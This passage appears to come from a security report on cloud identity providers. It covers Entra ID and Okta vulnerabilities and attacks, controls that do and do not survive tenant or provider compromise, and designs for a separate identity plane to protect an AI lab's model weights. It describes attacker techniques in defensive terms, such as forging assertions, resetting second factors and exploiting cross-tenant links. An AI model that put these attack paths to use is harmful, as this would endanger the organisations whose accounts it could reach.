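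Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had repaired it worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August Microsoft also stopped customers from obtaining Actor tokens for the old interface. It published the CVE on 4 September, and Mollema published the details on 17 September. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability re-scored to perfecrt 10 critical* quotes Tom Gallagher of Microsoft as saying the company had also sped up the old protocol's retirement.

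Microsoft's internal records showed no abuse. MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity of 10 and includes an assessment by CISA that lists only a proof of concept. Microsoft's records and the CISA assessment are good but inconclusive evidence that nobody exploited the flaw. Microsoft had missed Storm-0558's forged tokens until a customer complained, and Mollema does not say when the flaw first appeared or how far back Microsoft searched.

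### The flaws of 2026

Microsoft published at least six more critical flaws in Entra ID between January and September 2026. None has a known victim.

| Published | CVE number | Severity out of 10 | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | CVE-2026-24305 | 9.3 | Improper authorisation |
| April | CVE-2026-35431 | 10.0 | An attacker could make a Microsoft server send requests |
| May | CVE-2026-42901 | 10.0 | Failure to check where a request came from |
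| August | CVE-2026-69836 | 10.0 | An attacker could run code on the service |
| September | CVE-2026-62916 | 9.1 | A way around authentication |
| September | CVE-2026-83941 | 9.9 | Missing authorisation |

CIRCL's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's record of the January flaw, in which Microsoft credits the researchers Karel Rymes and Viacheslav Stratovych. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-35431* (2026) places the April flaw in Entitlement Management, a component of Entra ID. STAR Labs has similar entries for *CVE-2026-42901*, *CVE-2026-62916* and *CVE-2026-83941*. An attacker needed an existing login to exploit CVE-2026-83941, but not the other five.

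The August flaw sounds the most alarming because it could let an attacker run code inside Entra ID. The service rebuilt data objects from untrusted data, which an attacker could craft to make the service run their code. Code running inside an identity provider might be able to ignore tenant boundaries, or even reach signing keys. Microsoft has not said whether this code could have done either, and the severity score of 10 doesn't show whether it could.

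Many articles, including SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Patches Exploited Entra ID Vulnerability* and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Patches Entra ID RCE Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks*, also report wrongly that attackers used the flaw. Their claim matches the first version of Microsoft's (2026) record, published on 20 August, which marked the flaw as exploited. The next day, Microsoft changed the exploitation entry to "No" and added that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, but it did not explain the mistake.

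Microsoft repaired the August flaw before publishing the record and told customers they did not need to act. This saved customers work but left them little to investigate. The record does not include how long the flaw existed or what traces an attack would have left, so customers have to rely on Microsoft to tell them whether anyone used it.

#### A smaller flaw that attackers did use

Attackers did exploit a different flaw that year, in Entra Connect Health, a service that monitors the servers linking a company's office network to Entra ID. Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July 2026, found it on 9 November and fixed it on 19 November, according to *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (Markovic, 2026).

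The attackers read the email addresses of tenants' technical contacts and some configuration details, such as the type of licence and the time of the last directory synchronisation. They did not obtain passwords, tokens, working keys or information about Azure subscriptions. Microsoft found no unauthorised changes, but has not disclosed how many tenants' data the attackers read.

Separate tenants would not have kept these details private, but the attackers gained no power over anyone's accounts. The main danger is that the details would make a phishing message more convincing. Markovic quotes an administrator who gave the example of a fake warning that synchronisation had failed at 02:14. If an administrator fell for it, the result would be an ordinary tenant compromise, and a second tenant could limit the damage. Microsoft notified affected customers and published a script that shows what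 the attackers could have read.

### Is this only a Microsoft problem?

Microsoft's list of flaws is long partly because the company is open about them. Cloud providers do not always publish a CVE for a flaw they can fix without customers' help, so counting CVEs would make a provider that publishes none look safest. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that all cloud providers publish CVEs for such flaws, and Microsoft describes its August record as an effort to be more transparent.

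Other identity companies have lost secrets that customers depended on. The board reports that investigators have linked Storm-0558 to two earlier attacks. In the first, in 2009, intruders in Google's corporate network stole intellectual property and got into targeted Gmail accounts. They looked for the source code of login systems and for where companies kept the keys for login cookies. In the second, in 2011, intruders stole secret keys from RSA, whose SecurID devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. Okta's 2023 support-system breach also began at the provider, but the intruder stole individual customers' session tokens, not a key that worked for everyone.

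The board still judged Microsoft to be worse than its competitors. It called the 2023 attack preventable and found that other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked:

- Google rebuilt its identity system after the 2009 attack. Wherever possible, it now records each credential it issues in a database, so that it can reject a forgery even if the signature is valid.
- AWS gives each user or role separate keys and requires a signature on every request. A captured signature can only repeat the same action.
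- Oracle requires each tenant to have its own key pair for signing requests.

The third protection would have mattered most for tenant isolation, since a stolen key would have exposed only one customer. The board based its descriptions on what the companies told it in meetings, so the descriptions are better evidence of how the systems are designed than of how well they work.

The board notes that an outside service relying on a cloud company's identity provider cannot check credentials against a database, as Google does. For example, an AWS account that accepts sign-ins from Entra ID can check the signature on an assertion but cannot look in Microsoft's database to see whether Microsoft issued it.

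### Tenant isolation and provider independence

A customer can have tenant isolation, where control of one tenant gives no access to another, without having provider independence. An account is independent of an identity provider when it accepts nothing the provider vouches for, so a failure at the provider gives no access to the account.

Suppose an AI lab keeps its model weights in an AWS account and lets staff sign in to it through a second Entra tenant, which has no links to the corporate one. An intruder who becomes Global Administrator of the corporate tenant cannot use that role to enter the second tenant. But with the flaw that Mollema found, an attacker could have become Global Administrator of the second tenant directly, added a user to the right group and entered the AWS account. If the account had trusted only local AWS users or a different company's identity provider, the flaw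 would not have given the attacker access.

The lab would still depend on AWS itself. It would have less choice in Azure, where its subscriptions would rely on Entra ID no matter which company's sign-in page its staff used.

How independent two tenants are also depends on whether they share signing keys. Microsoft runs "national clouds", separate versions of its services for certain countries and governments, with their own signing keys. Mollema had no access to one but thought it unlikely that a token from the ordinary cloud would have worked there. Tenants within the same national cloud could probably still have attacked each other. Separate keys help only if the system that receives a token checks which key should have signed it. Microsoft's consumer and business systems had separate keys in 2023, but Exchange Online accepted tokens signed with the wrong one.

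Some failures at a provider affect only one tenant. In the Okta support-system breach, a customer with two tenants would have exposed only the one whose administrator had uploaded a session recording. A second tenant would also have helped against the more common attacks, which start with a customer's own staff or applications. Neither of the two confirmed thefts from cloud infrastructure in the previous section, by Storm-0501 and Storm-2949, depended on a flaw in Entra ID.

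Publicly known attacks on the provider itself are rarer, and they come from a different kind of attacker. Storm-0558, which researchers have tracked for more than 20 years, has repeatedly targeted the companies that others trust to check identities. A customer can reasonably accept the risk if it has nothing of interest to such a group, but one whose files a foreign government would want has to assume that its identity provider is a target too.

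## How much can be protected while keeping one identity provider?

A company that keeps one identity provider can prevent many session compromises, in which an attacker acts as one user. It can also make a tenant compromise, in which the attacker controls an administrator account, much harder. But once an attacker controls the tenant or the provider's own service, only controls outside the provider still help.

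| Control | Session compromise | Tenant compromise | Provider compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Prevents phishing, not token theft | Helps prevent it, no use afterwards | No effect |
| Separate administrator accounts and devices | Keep powerful rights out of everyday sessions | Help prevent it, no use afterwards | No effect |
| Temporary privileges | Limit what a stolen session can do | Help prevent it, no use afterwards | No effect |
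| Sessions bound to a device or network | Stop most copied tokens | Help prevent it, no use afterwards | No effect |
| Strict recovery rules | Prevent fraudulent resets | Help prevent it, no use afterwards | No effect |
| Second check by the cloud | Stops a thief who has only the provider's token | Works if the tenant's administrators cannot reset it | Works if another company runs the cloud |
| Two-person approval outside the provider | Protects the chosen action | Protects the chosen action | Protects the chosen action |
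| Organisation-wide limits | Cap the damage | Cap the damage if the provider's users cannot change them | Same as for a tenant compromise |
| Alerts | Warn the company | Warn the company | Warn only if the cloud account logs something odd |

### At the provider

A passkey works only on the genuine website, so an employee cannot reveal it to a fake one. Microsoft (2026) began making passkeys the default in Entra ID on 1 September 2026. Entra ID now prompts people who can confirm a sign-in by text message or phone call to register a passkey. On 1 February 2027 Microsoft will stop sending the texts and making the calls itself, and anyone who still relies on them will have to register a passkey before signing in. Administrators can postpone the change until then, according to *Passkeys by default and retirement of Microsoft-provided SMS and voice authentication* (2026).

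Okta has a weaker rule for its admin console, where a mistake does the most damage. Okta (2025) announced that every tenant now requires multifactor authentication there but accepts any two kinds of factor. A common combination is a password and a push notification, and a caller can talk an administrator into approving the notification. *Okta's Secure by Design Pledge* (Bradbury, 2025) describes a stronger default for new tenants, whose new sign-in policies have since April 2025 required a phishing-resistant method from anyone who has registered one.

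Registering a passkey adds little protection if the account also accepts a weaker sign-in method. Okta's *Threat actors* describes fake sign-in pages that try to convince users their security key is defective, so that they choose another method. This works only if the user has a weaker method and the company's policy allows it. Microsoft's *System-preferred authentication now applies to first-factor authentication* (2026) says that Entra ID now selects the user's most secure registered method by default. A company that wants to stop this attack still has to forbid the weaker methods.

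Microsoft says multifactor authentication can block more than 99.2% of account compromise attacks. That figure presumably includes many crude attempts to guess passwords, so it is a poor guide to how well multifactor authentication protects a company targeted by a skilled group.

#### Administrators and their sessions

Administrators should have a second account for administrative work and use it on a device reserved for that work. A phishing email or a malicious browser extension then reaches only the everyday account. Okta recommends letting only registered devices open the admin console. BeyondTrust had a similar rule in 2023, which kept an intruder out of the console but not the API.

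Temporary privileges reduce what a thief can do with a stolen session. If an administrator activates a powerful role for two hours in a 40-hour week, a session stolen at a random time during working hours has a 1 in 20 chance of having that role. The thief may still be able to request it, so activation should require a fresh second factor or a colleague's approval. Okta and Microsoft both offer temporary roles. Bradbury also lists a default setting that, since April 2025, has required administrators of new Okta tenants to authenticate again before they change a policy.

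Since October 2023, Okta's default has been to end an administrator's console session if a request arrives through a different network operator. An attacker can pass this check by renting a server from the same operator. Bradbury describes a stricter default, introduced in August 2024, that binds all of an administrator's web and API requests to the IP address used at sign-in. This would have covered the API that BeyondTrust's intruder used. But Bradbury's list applies to new tenants, and Okta describes IP binding as optional in a security whitepaper updated in August 2026, so companies with an older tenant may need to check whether it is turned on.

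Binding the session to the device is better still. The browser must prove it holds a secret key stored on the computer, so a cookie copied to another machine is useless. In August 2026, Okta's support for this in Chrome was still in early access, and *Week in brief* (2026), from a site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, listed Entra ID's version for browser access to Azure management as a preview. Malware that works through the administrator's own browser can get around either kind of binding.

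#### Enrolment and recovery

As sign-in gets harder to attack, criminals target the steps around it, such as passkey enrolment. Okta has tracked callers who do this since April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports Okta's finding that organisations often targeted by serious attackers almost always have users enrolled in phishing-resistant methods. Enrolment therefore doesn't deter these attackers.

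Okta advises companies to protect enrolment and recovery with the same rules they use for sign-in, such as requiring a phishing-resistant factor, a managed device or a trusted network. An employee who has lost their only security key may be unable to meet these rules. A company can avoid most of these cases by issuing each employee two keys at the start, and can require administrators who lose both to appear in person.

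Microsoft has tightened password resets too. Entra ID used to accept any phone number or email address in a user's profile, even if the user had not registered it for resets. From 7 September 2026 it was due to accept only registered methods, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Entra ID Password Resets Will Soon Require Registered Authentication Methods*. Microsoft will remove security questions in March 2027. These changes stop an attacker who has edited a profile or looked up the answer to a security question, but they would probably not have stopped Storm-2949, whose victims approved the resets on their own phones.

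#### Programs

Rules about passkeys and devices don't apply to a program that signs in with its own secret, as the ConnectWise application did. Often the most useful restriction is to limit the addresses a program can connect from, since a server's address changes far less than an employee's. Okta now prompts administrators to list the permitted addresses for each new API token. Such a limit blocked the Salesloft thieves when they tried to use a stolen token against Okta in 2025. The service that receives the token has to enforce the limit, and Entra ID's sign-in conditions still don't cover applications from another tenant.

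### Why the provider cannot check itself

All of these controls are settings in the tenant or functions of the provider's service. An attacker with enough administrator rights can switch off the settings or enrol a factor that satisfies them, and one who holds the signing key doesn't need to do either.

Adding another check at the same provider doesn't help once an attacker controls the tenant or has its signing key. Suppose the AI lab requires anyone entering its training account to touch a security key again, and relies on Okta to enforce this. AWS receives only a signed assertion from Okta, so it can't check the security key itself. An attacker who controls the tenant can register their own key for the chosen employee and then sign in. An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge the assertion without signing in.

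Okta has the same problem when administrators sign in to its admin console through another identity provider. Okta used to count such a sign-in as a single factor, even if the administrator had already used a second factor with the other provider. Its newer "claims sharing" feature lets the other provider report which factors the administrator used, and Okta accepts the report as proof of multifactor authentication. This is convenient and helped Okta reach 100%, but an attacker who controls the other provider can falsely report that one of these administrators used a second factor.

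A repeated check at the same provider still helps against someone who has only a stolen cookie, because that person cannot touch the employee's security key.

### In the cloud accounts

A second check can withstand a tenant compromise only if it has its own record of who holds which key. Google's post-SSO verification meets this condition because users register their second factor with Google, so an Okta administrator can't replace it. Google leaves the check off by default for companies that use single sign-on. Google Cloud suggests turning it on for privileged users who already have Google credentials as a fallback for outages, since they have already done most of the setup.

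In Azure, how much a second sign-in factor protects an account depends on which provider handles the first. Microsoft has required multifactor authentication for Azure portal sign-ins in every tenant since March 2025, and its *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* describes a second phase covering command-line tools and other software that people use to manage resources. If staff sign in through Okta, Entra ID can provide a separate check, as long as it is not set to accept Okta's confirmation that one has already taken place. If Entra ID is the company's only identity provider, a Global Administrator can reset the second factor. Storm-0501 passed Entra ID's multifactor check by registering its own second factor.

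In *Question About Azure MFA Phase 2 Enforcement Behavior*, AzureTest04 (2026) asked on Microsoft's help forum why the command-line tools still did not prompt for a second factor. The forum's AI assistant replied that the second phase requires one for creating, changing and deleting resources, but not for reading them. If that is right, the second phase protects better against destruction than against theft by copying.

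IAM Identity Center relies on the shared identity provider for the second factor. To have a second factor on AWS that the provider doesn't control, the lab would need local AWS users with hardware keys, who sign in without going through the provider.

#### Approval by a second person

Okta and Microsoft can both require a colleague's approval before an administrator receives a powerful role. This defends well against a stolen session or a dishonest employee, but it fails against a tenant compromise because the attacker can impersonate the approver.

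Approvers therefore need identities that the tenant's administrators cannot reset. One low-tech way to do this is to keep the credentials for a sensitive role in a safe whose combination is split between two people. An attacker who can edit every group in Okta still can't get the second half of the combination that way. Opening the safe is too slow for daily work, but it could work for changing the policy on an encryption key, which may happen only a few times a year.

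#### Limits that apply to everyone

A company can also limit what any role in an account may do. AWS calls these limits service control policies. They don't grant permissions, but if a policy forbids an action, even an administrator of the affected account can't perform it. The lab might forbid everyone in the training account from changing the role that decrypts the weights, or from using that role outside the lab's network.

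These limits would apply to an intruder who came in through Okta and became an administrator of the training account, but an administrator of the management account can remove them. The lab therefore has to keep Okta's users and groups out of the management account and any account to which it has delegated control of permissions or policies. This is probably the most valuable change a company on AWS can make without adding another identity provider, and it causes little inconvenience because few people need those accounts.

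Access limits must still allow staff to do their work. If a research engineer can run a program to load the weights in the training account, an attacker impersonating the engineer can do the same. The lab could block outgoing connections so that the program can't send the weights out, or require two people to approve new code. But whoever controls Okta can still read the weights as long as any employee can read them alone after signing in through Okta.

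#### Alerts

Security teams should at least have an alert for each change that could let someone who controls the provider take over accounts. In Okta, these changes include adding an identity provider or a Super Administrator. Bradbury says Okta's log now records the settings before and after an administrator changes a critical policy, so an investigator can see what to restore. On AWS, a company can watch for new permission sets and for roles that trust an unfamiliar provider.

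The Azure event to watch for is "Assigns the caller to User Access Administrator role", which appears when a Global Administrator takes control of the subscriptions. Microsoft explains that Azure keeps this event in the Directory Activity log, so a team that collects only the standard activity log will miss it. An organization can give security staff access to the Directory Activity log without giving them any power over the subscriptions.

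Alerts give the company a chance to respond, but often only a small one. Storm-2949 took four minutes to open a key vault and read dozens of secrets. The alerts also have to reach someone, and if they go to a mailbox that staff open through Okta, an attacker who controls Okta may read them first.

### When the provider is down

Okta divides its customers among separate copies of its service, called cells. At 9:20 a.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2026, it learned of a fault affecting sign-ins in one cell, OK6. Okta's notice, reproduced in outages.live's *Okta* (2026), warned that users might be unable to sign in to Okta or to any application that relied on it. In July, a fault at another company had prevented some customers on several cells from logging in for about half an hour, according to Okta's notice on the status tracker Pingoru.

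Okta advertises 99.99% uptime, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. A half-hour outage is a nuisance for most companies, but it is more serious during a break-in. Some faults leave sign-in working but block administrators. Pingoru's *Okta incident* (2025) reproduces a notice in which Okta said it had made its cell OK6 read-only for a time on 26 December 2025 because of a fault. People could still sign in, but administrators couldn't change users or settings. A customer that discovered an intruder during that time could not have removed the intruder's administrator role.

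An emergency access account has its own credentials and does not use normal single sign-on, so administrators can still sign in when the identity provider fails. Google Cloud recommends two to five of these accounts per directory, all with super admin rights and none assigned to a particular employee. Each should have at least two hardware security keys. Google advises against keeping the passwords in password-manager software and prefers storing them physically, in a different place from the keys. It also advises against changing the passwords automatically, because the program that changes them would need super admin rights.

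Microsoft similarly recommends that companies using Entra ID keep two or more emergency accounts, created in Entra ID rather than synced from an on-premises directory. These accounts should sign in with a passkey or certificate, and the method should differ from the one ordinary administrators use, so that one failure doesn't lock everyone out. Staff should test the accounts at least every 90 days.

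Emergency accounts also guard against a company's own mistakes with temporary privileges. If every top administrator needs approval to activate their role and nobody has named an approver, the default approvers are the active administrators, but there are none. Microsoft points out that this locks everyone out of managing the tenant. Emergency accounts prevent this because they hold the Global Administrator role permanently.

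#### A remedy and a way in

If an intruder takes over the lab's Okta tenant, an emergency account lets the lab sign in to its cloud and disconnect Okta, even if the intruder has reset every employee's second factor. But to be dependable, the account must lack many of the protections that other administrators have. Its role never expires. Microsoft says to exclude it from any sign-in rule that could block it, including device rules, and Google says to exempt at least one account from its access policies. Anyone who obtains the account's credentials therefore has complete control of the lab's cloud at any time.

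Storm-0501 showed how dangerous such an account can be when a company neglects it. The group took over a Global Administrator account that came from the office directory and had no second factor, which broke two of Microsoft's rules for emergency accounts, although Microsoft did not describe it as an emergency account.

Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* suggests exempting at least one account from multifactor authentication in case the authentication service fails. This is poor advice for a company with anything valuable to protect, and it conflicts with Microsoft's guidance to give every emergency account a passkey or certificate. The guide more sensibly recommends storing the credentials so that no one can retrieve them alone.

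Staff almost never use emergency accounts, so a company can set an alert for every sign-in. Google recommends notifying the security team of any successful or failed login, and Microsoft also recommends a review after each use. An emergency account's usefulness also depends on where it is. One in Entra ID helps when Okta fails, but a hostile Global Administrator in the same tenant can delete it.

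### A second provider for the same accounts

The next step beyond emergency accounts is a spare identity provider. Giant Swarm runs clusters of servers for other companies, and its staff used GitHub to sign in to the clusters from which they managed everything else. A program called Dex passed the sign-ins from GitHub to those clusters. If GitHub failed, engineers could lose access to customers' systems as well. *Ensure no single point of failure in management cluster access* (2023) records Giant Swarm's decision that year to add Azure AD, now called Entra ID, alongside GitHub.

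The decision made sense for keeping engineers working, but an attacker could now enter the clusters through either provider. Giant Swarm also acknowledged that both providers depended on Dex, so a fault in Dex would still block single sign-on.

For emergencies, the company kept a fixed credential in 1Password that bypassed Dex and both providers. This made it an independent fallback, but staff did not replace it regularly and could not easily revoke it. If it leaked, they would have to replace the cluster's certificate authority and all its certificates.

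Suppose, for illustration, that each of two providers has a 1% chance of being down on a given day and a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that they fail independently. If the accounts accept either provider, staff lose access only when both are down, which has a 0.01% chance of happening on a given day. But the yearly chance that an attacker controls at least one provider rises from 1% to 1.99%. If the accounts require both providers, an attacker has to compromise both, which has a 0.01% chance of happening in a given year, but the daily chance that staff are locked out rises to 1.99% because either outage is enough.

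Google Cloud advises companies to prepare a backup provider's settings in advance but assign them to users only during an outage, so an attacker who controls the backup gains nothing the rest of the time. Google warns that the backup may be less secure than the main provider, but suggests saving money by reusing an existing office sign-in server such as AD FS. CyberArk's researchers showed how to steal a signing key from AD FS, so a company that reuses such a server has to protect it as carefully as a main provider such as Okta, even if it rarely uses the backup.

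Sometimes a backup identity provider doesn't help because the fault is in the service people are signing in to. On 19 November 2026, dbt Cloud, a service for preparing data, changed its own configuration and disconnected customers' single sign-on. This could have happened even if all the customers' identity providers were working. APIStatus.watch's *dbt Cloud outage* (2026) shows that sign-ins failed from about 08:03 UTC and that the company reported a fix at 12:19.

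Giant Swarm wanted redundancy, which gives the same accounts more than one way in. The lab could instead use the same two providers for separation, so that different accounts have different ways in. Okta would serve the corporate, evaluation and inference accounts, and the second provider would serve the training, encryption-key and management accounts. An Okta outage would then stop work in only three of the six accounts. An attacker who controlled Okta would also be confined to those three, provided the second provider was independent of Okta.

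## What makes a second identity plane independent?

Two identity planes are independent if control of one gives no control of the other. An identity plane is everything that determines who may act in a group of accounts: the directory, the sign-in service, the administrators, their devices and the procedures for replacing a lost login. The AI lab could put its training, encryption-key and management accounts behind a second identity provider, but it has to separate the whole plane to make them independent of Okta. For example, if the corporate IT team manages the laptops that the second provider's administrators use, an intruder who takes over the team's software can reach both providers.

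### Five designs, from least to most independent

The table shows whether the protected accounts stay safe when an attacker compromises the corporate plane, assuming that nothing else connects the two.

| Design | Session compromise | Tenant compromise | Provider compromise | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate administrator accounts in one tenant | Safe, unless the session is an administrator's | Not safe | Not safe | A second login and device for each administrator |
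| Second tenant, same vendor | Safe | Safe | Safe only if the failure stays within one tenant | Duplicate licences, settings and monitoring |
| Second vendor | Safe | Safe | Safe | A second contract and staff who know a second product |
| Self-run provider | Safe | Safe | Safe | Servers, updates, a signing key and staff on call |
| Identities local to the protected accounts | Safe | Safe | Safe | Managing every login by hand |

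Separate administrator accounts take little work to set up, but the tenant's top administrators can reset an employee's second login as easily as the first. Microsoft also warns that an Azure role assigned high in the hierarchy can give more access at lower levels than the administrator intended.

A second tenant has its own administrators, settings and logs. According to Microsoft's *Resource isolation with multiple tenants*, people in other tenants can't list what it contains. Microsoft distinguishes resource isolation, where the systems are in a separate tenant but staff may enter it with their corporate identities, from identity isolation, where the second tenant accepts no outside identities. Its example of identity isolation is a fictional company, Fabrikam, that keeps the software it sells to customers in a tenant with only local accounts, no guests and a few secure workstations. Only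 identity isolation qualifies for the second row of the table.

A second identity plane takes a lot of work to run. Microsoft's *Best practices for all isolation architectures* lists what a team must set up in each new tenant, including licences, billing, policies, log collection, administrators' workstations and emergency access accounts. If 15 of the lab's staff need access and each gets a separate laptop and two security keys, the lab has to buy and look after 15 laptops and 30 keys. Microsoft (2026) adds that staff face more approvals and tighter limits on where they can sign in from, and that somebody has to check the settings in both tenants as they change.

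Using a second vendor removes the dependence on the first vendor's software and signing keys, which a second tenant with the first vendor would not. But the protected accounts then depend on another company that might be breached. The lab's security team also has to learn a second product, and can't simply copy its settings and alerts across. The two systems are independent only if administrators sign in to the second vendor's console without using Okta, because otherwise whoever controlled Okta would control both.

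A lab that runs its own provider holds the signing key, so a break-in at an identity company doesn't give intruders access to the lab's accounts. But the lab has to install security updates promptly, guard the key and repair faults at night. The victims of the SolarWinds campaign ran their own sign-in servers, and the intruders forged assertions anyway. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had retired AD FS, its software for such servers, from its own "productivity environment". Microsoft sells the replacement, Entra ID, so this is weak evidence against self-run providers in general. A small server for 15 people that can't be reached from the internet would also be a much harder target than one that serves a whole office network.

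Local identities depend only on the cloud company, which the accounts already depend on. On AWS, local identities are IAM users with hardware security keys. Sign-in doesn't rely on assertions from an outside service, so an attacker can't get in by forging one. The drawback is that someone has to manage a separate login for each person in each account, which is reasonable for two people who look after encryption keys but not for 200 engineers.

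### What each cloud requires

On AWS, a team can't use IAM Identity Center to add a second identity provider for account access. According to AWS's *Organization instances of IAM Identity Center*, each management account can have only one organisation-wide instance, which accepts one outside identity provider. A team can also create a separate instance inside a single member account, but according to AWS's *Organization and account instances of IAM Identity Center* (2025), that instance can sign people in only to certain applications and can't give them access to AWS accounts.

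Apart from local users, this leaves two options. The first is to connect the second provider directly to each protected account. This is less convenient because, according to AWS, staff open each account through its own icon at the provider, and command-line access needs custom software. The lab also has to move the management account to the second provider, since an administrator in the management account could reconnect the other accounts to Okta.

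The other option is a second AWS organisation with its own management account and its own Identity Center. AWS describes access management in separate organisations as fully independent, with no built-in access from one to the other. The lab would lose volume discounts across the two and would have to duplicate its policies, audit logs and security work. It also could not use AWS's built-in tools to share networks or machine images between them. AWS suggests starting with one organisation and adding another only when the need for isolation outweighs these drawbacks. AWS's *Multiple organizations* says that most customers are best served by one organisation for production and one for testing.

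A second organisation also hides the staff list from an intruder in the evaluation account. Within one organisation, AWS by default lets users with access to any member account read Identity Center's users and groups, so the intruder could learn who has access to the model weights and target those people. If the lab stays with one organisation, it can block this with a service control policy.

An Azure subscription can trust only one tenant, according to Microsoft's *Azure resource management fundamentals*, so the lab needs a second tenant. Microsoft advises against giving product teams the Owner role, partly because the role would let them move a subscription to another tenant. A second tenant is the most separation the lab can get in Azure, because every subscription relies on Entra ID. The last three designs therefore give full independence from Entra ID only outside Azure.

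On Google Cloud, a directory can send different users to different outside providers, but those users still share the directory's super admins. A fully separate plane therefore requires a second directory and organisation, with new users and preferably its own internet domain.

### Links that rejoin two planes

Staff tend to connect separate planes again, usually for good practical reasons. Seven links deserve particular attention.

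The first is an application that spans tenants, since whoever controls its home tenant can use the application's rights in all the others. Microsoft nevertheless advises companies to build tools for several tenants as one shared application, because this avoids installing a copy in each. Robbins's company, SpecterOps, generally recommends against giving any application from another tenant complete control of a company's own tenant. Microsoft gives safer advice about automation that works across environments, which is to run it in the most secure environment and let it fetch data from the others.

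Guest users also link the two tenants. A guest signs in at their home tenant, so an attacker who controls the corporate tenant can impersonate any employee whom the protected tenant has invited. The protected tenant can require its own second factor, but some companies configure it to trust the one the guest used at home. The attacker can then satisfy that check too. An administrator who mistakenly deletes an employee's corporate account may also cut off the employee's access to the protected tenant.

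*Microsoft Entra Tenant Governance* (Dadzie, 2026) describes a newer service that makes a similar connection without guest accounts, letting one central tenant administer many others. According to Microsoft's *Cross-tenant delegated administration* (2026), administrators sign in with their central-tenant credentials and need no account in the tenant they are managing. Their rights depend on membership of groups in the central tenant, so an intruder who can edit those groups gains the same rights. Any tenant that staff create through the service is connected this way from the start. This is a sensible way to control forgotten test tenants, but it would defeat the purpose of a tenant meant to survive the loss of the central one.

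Directory synchronisation, the third link, let Storm-0501 cross between a victim's tenants in 2025. Microsoft (2026) names three ways an intruder can cross. The intruder may take over an office account that the company copies into both tenants, a group managed in the office directory may grant access in both, or both may rely on the same signals about which devices are safe. Microsoft recommends giving each tenant its own office directory and copying no user into more than one tenant. For a plane with 15 users, creating the accounts by hand is simpler than synchronising them.

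Two identity planes are not independent if an employee uses the same laptop for both, even with separate accounts, passwords and security keys. Malware on the laptop can act through any session open in the browser. An administrator who can use management software to install programs on every corporate computer can also install malware on that laptop. Staff therefore need a separate device for the protected plane, and that plane's own administrators should manage it.

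The help desk is the fifth link. If the same help desk can reset logins on both planes, one convincing call, like those that fooled Okta customers in 2023, can defeat the separation. The lab could instead have a few people on the protected plane handle its resets. Microsoft suggests letting people register a new sign-in method only from workstations at a location they have to visit.

Deployment pipelines, which install new software automatically, are the sixth. If a pipeline can change roles or programs in the training account, so can anyone who can change the pipeline's instructions. Microsoft recommends using pipelines for routine work and reserving direct human access for emergencies. This reduces the number of people with powerful logins, but if the pipeline takes its code from a corporate system that staff enter through Okta, anyone who controls Okta can reach the training account through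 it. The lab can run the pipeline on the protected plane and require somebody there to approve each change.

Finally, the lab needs to keep the recovery mailboxes for its AWS root users and the second provider's top administrators on a separate email service whose login does not depend on Okta.

#### Finding them, and keeping the useful ones

Dadzie describes a tool that finds tenants connected to a company's own by checking for guest access, applications that span tenants and shared billing. This is a useful start, but the tool cannot find a shared laptop, help desk or recovery mailbox. Microsoft also acknowledges that Azure Lighthouse, a service for managing another tenant's subscriptions, has no API that lets the managing tenant list all the subscriptions its users can access through the service. The owners of a protected tenant therefore have to look for these grants in their own tenant.

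A better check is to ask, for each administrator of the protected plane, who can reset their login, install software on their laptop, read their recovery email or change the code they deploy. If any of those people are on the corporate plane, the protected plane still depends on it.

The lab should keep some connections between the protected plane and other systems. When an employee leaves, their accounts on both planes need to be disabled. The protected plane can fetch a list of leavers from the personnel system and disable their accounts, without letting that system create accounts or grant roles. An intruder who altered the list could then lock people out but not get in. Microsoft recommends an alert if such automation starts removing an unusual number of accounts. The security team should also compare events on both planes, since a warning about an employee's corporate account is a reason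 to check their protected one.

### When a second plane makes things worse

A second plane is also a new target, and the lab may protect it badly. A simple model shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Let:

- q be the chance that the corporate plane falls to an attacker in a given year
- c be the chance that its fall carries over to the second plane
- r be the chance that the second plane falls by itself in that year.

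If all accounts share the corporate plane, compromising it also compromises the protected accounts, so their yearly risk is q. With a second plane, an attacker can get in by compromising that plane directly, with probability r, or by compromising the corporate plane and crossing over, with probability cq. If these two events are independent, the yearly risk is r + cq − rcq, which is about r + cq when the probabilities are small.

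Separation helps only if r + cq is less than q, that is, if r is less than (1 − c)q. For example, when q is 5% and c is 20%, the second plane reduces the risk only if r, its own yearly chance of falling, is below 4%.

| Arrangement | q | c | r | Approximate yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared plane | 5% | – | – | 5% |
| Separate and well run | 5% | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| Separate but neglected | 5% | 20% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
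| Well run but closely linked | 5% | 80% | 1% | 5% |
| Well run with few links | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1.25% |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody publishes real values for q, c or r, and they would differ between companies. The model is still useful for comparing mistakes. The neglected plane is worse than no separation, and the closely linked one costs money without reducing the risk.

If each of the seven links above independently had a 3% chance of letting an intruder cross, c would be about 19%. Cutting four of them would reduce it to about 9%. But even a plane with no links would have a risk of r, so once a company has cut the worst links, it gains more by protecting the second plane itself than by cutting the rest.

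A more independent design can also raise r. A second vendor reduces c, because a flaw at the first vendor no longer affects the second plane, but r may rise if the security team doesn't know the new product well. This trade-off is stronger for a self-run provider. A company with a small security team may be safer with a well-run second tenant than with a badly run server of its own.

We can expect r to be lower than q because a plane with 15 users, no email, no guests and few applications gives an attacker far fewer ways in than a corporate tenant with thousands of employees. But people may neglect a small system they rarely use, which raises r. In Midnight Blizzard's attack on Microsoft, r was high because a test tenant had been neglected, and c was high because of an old application.

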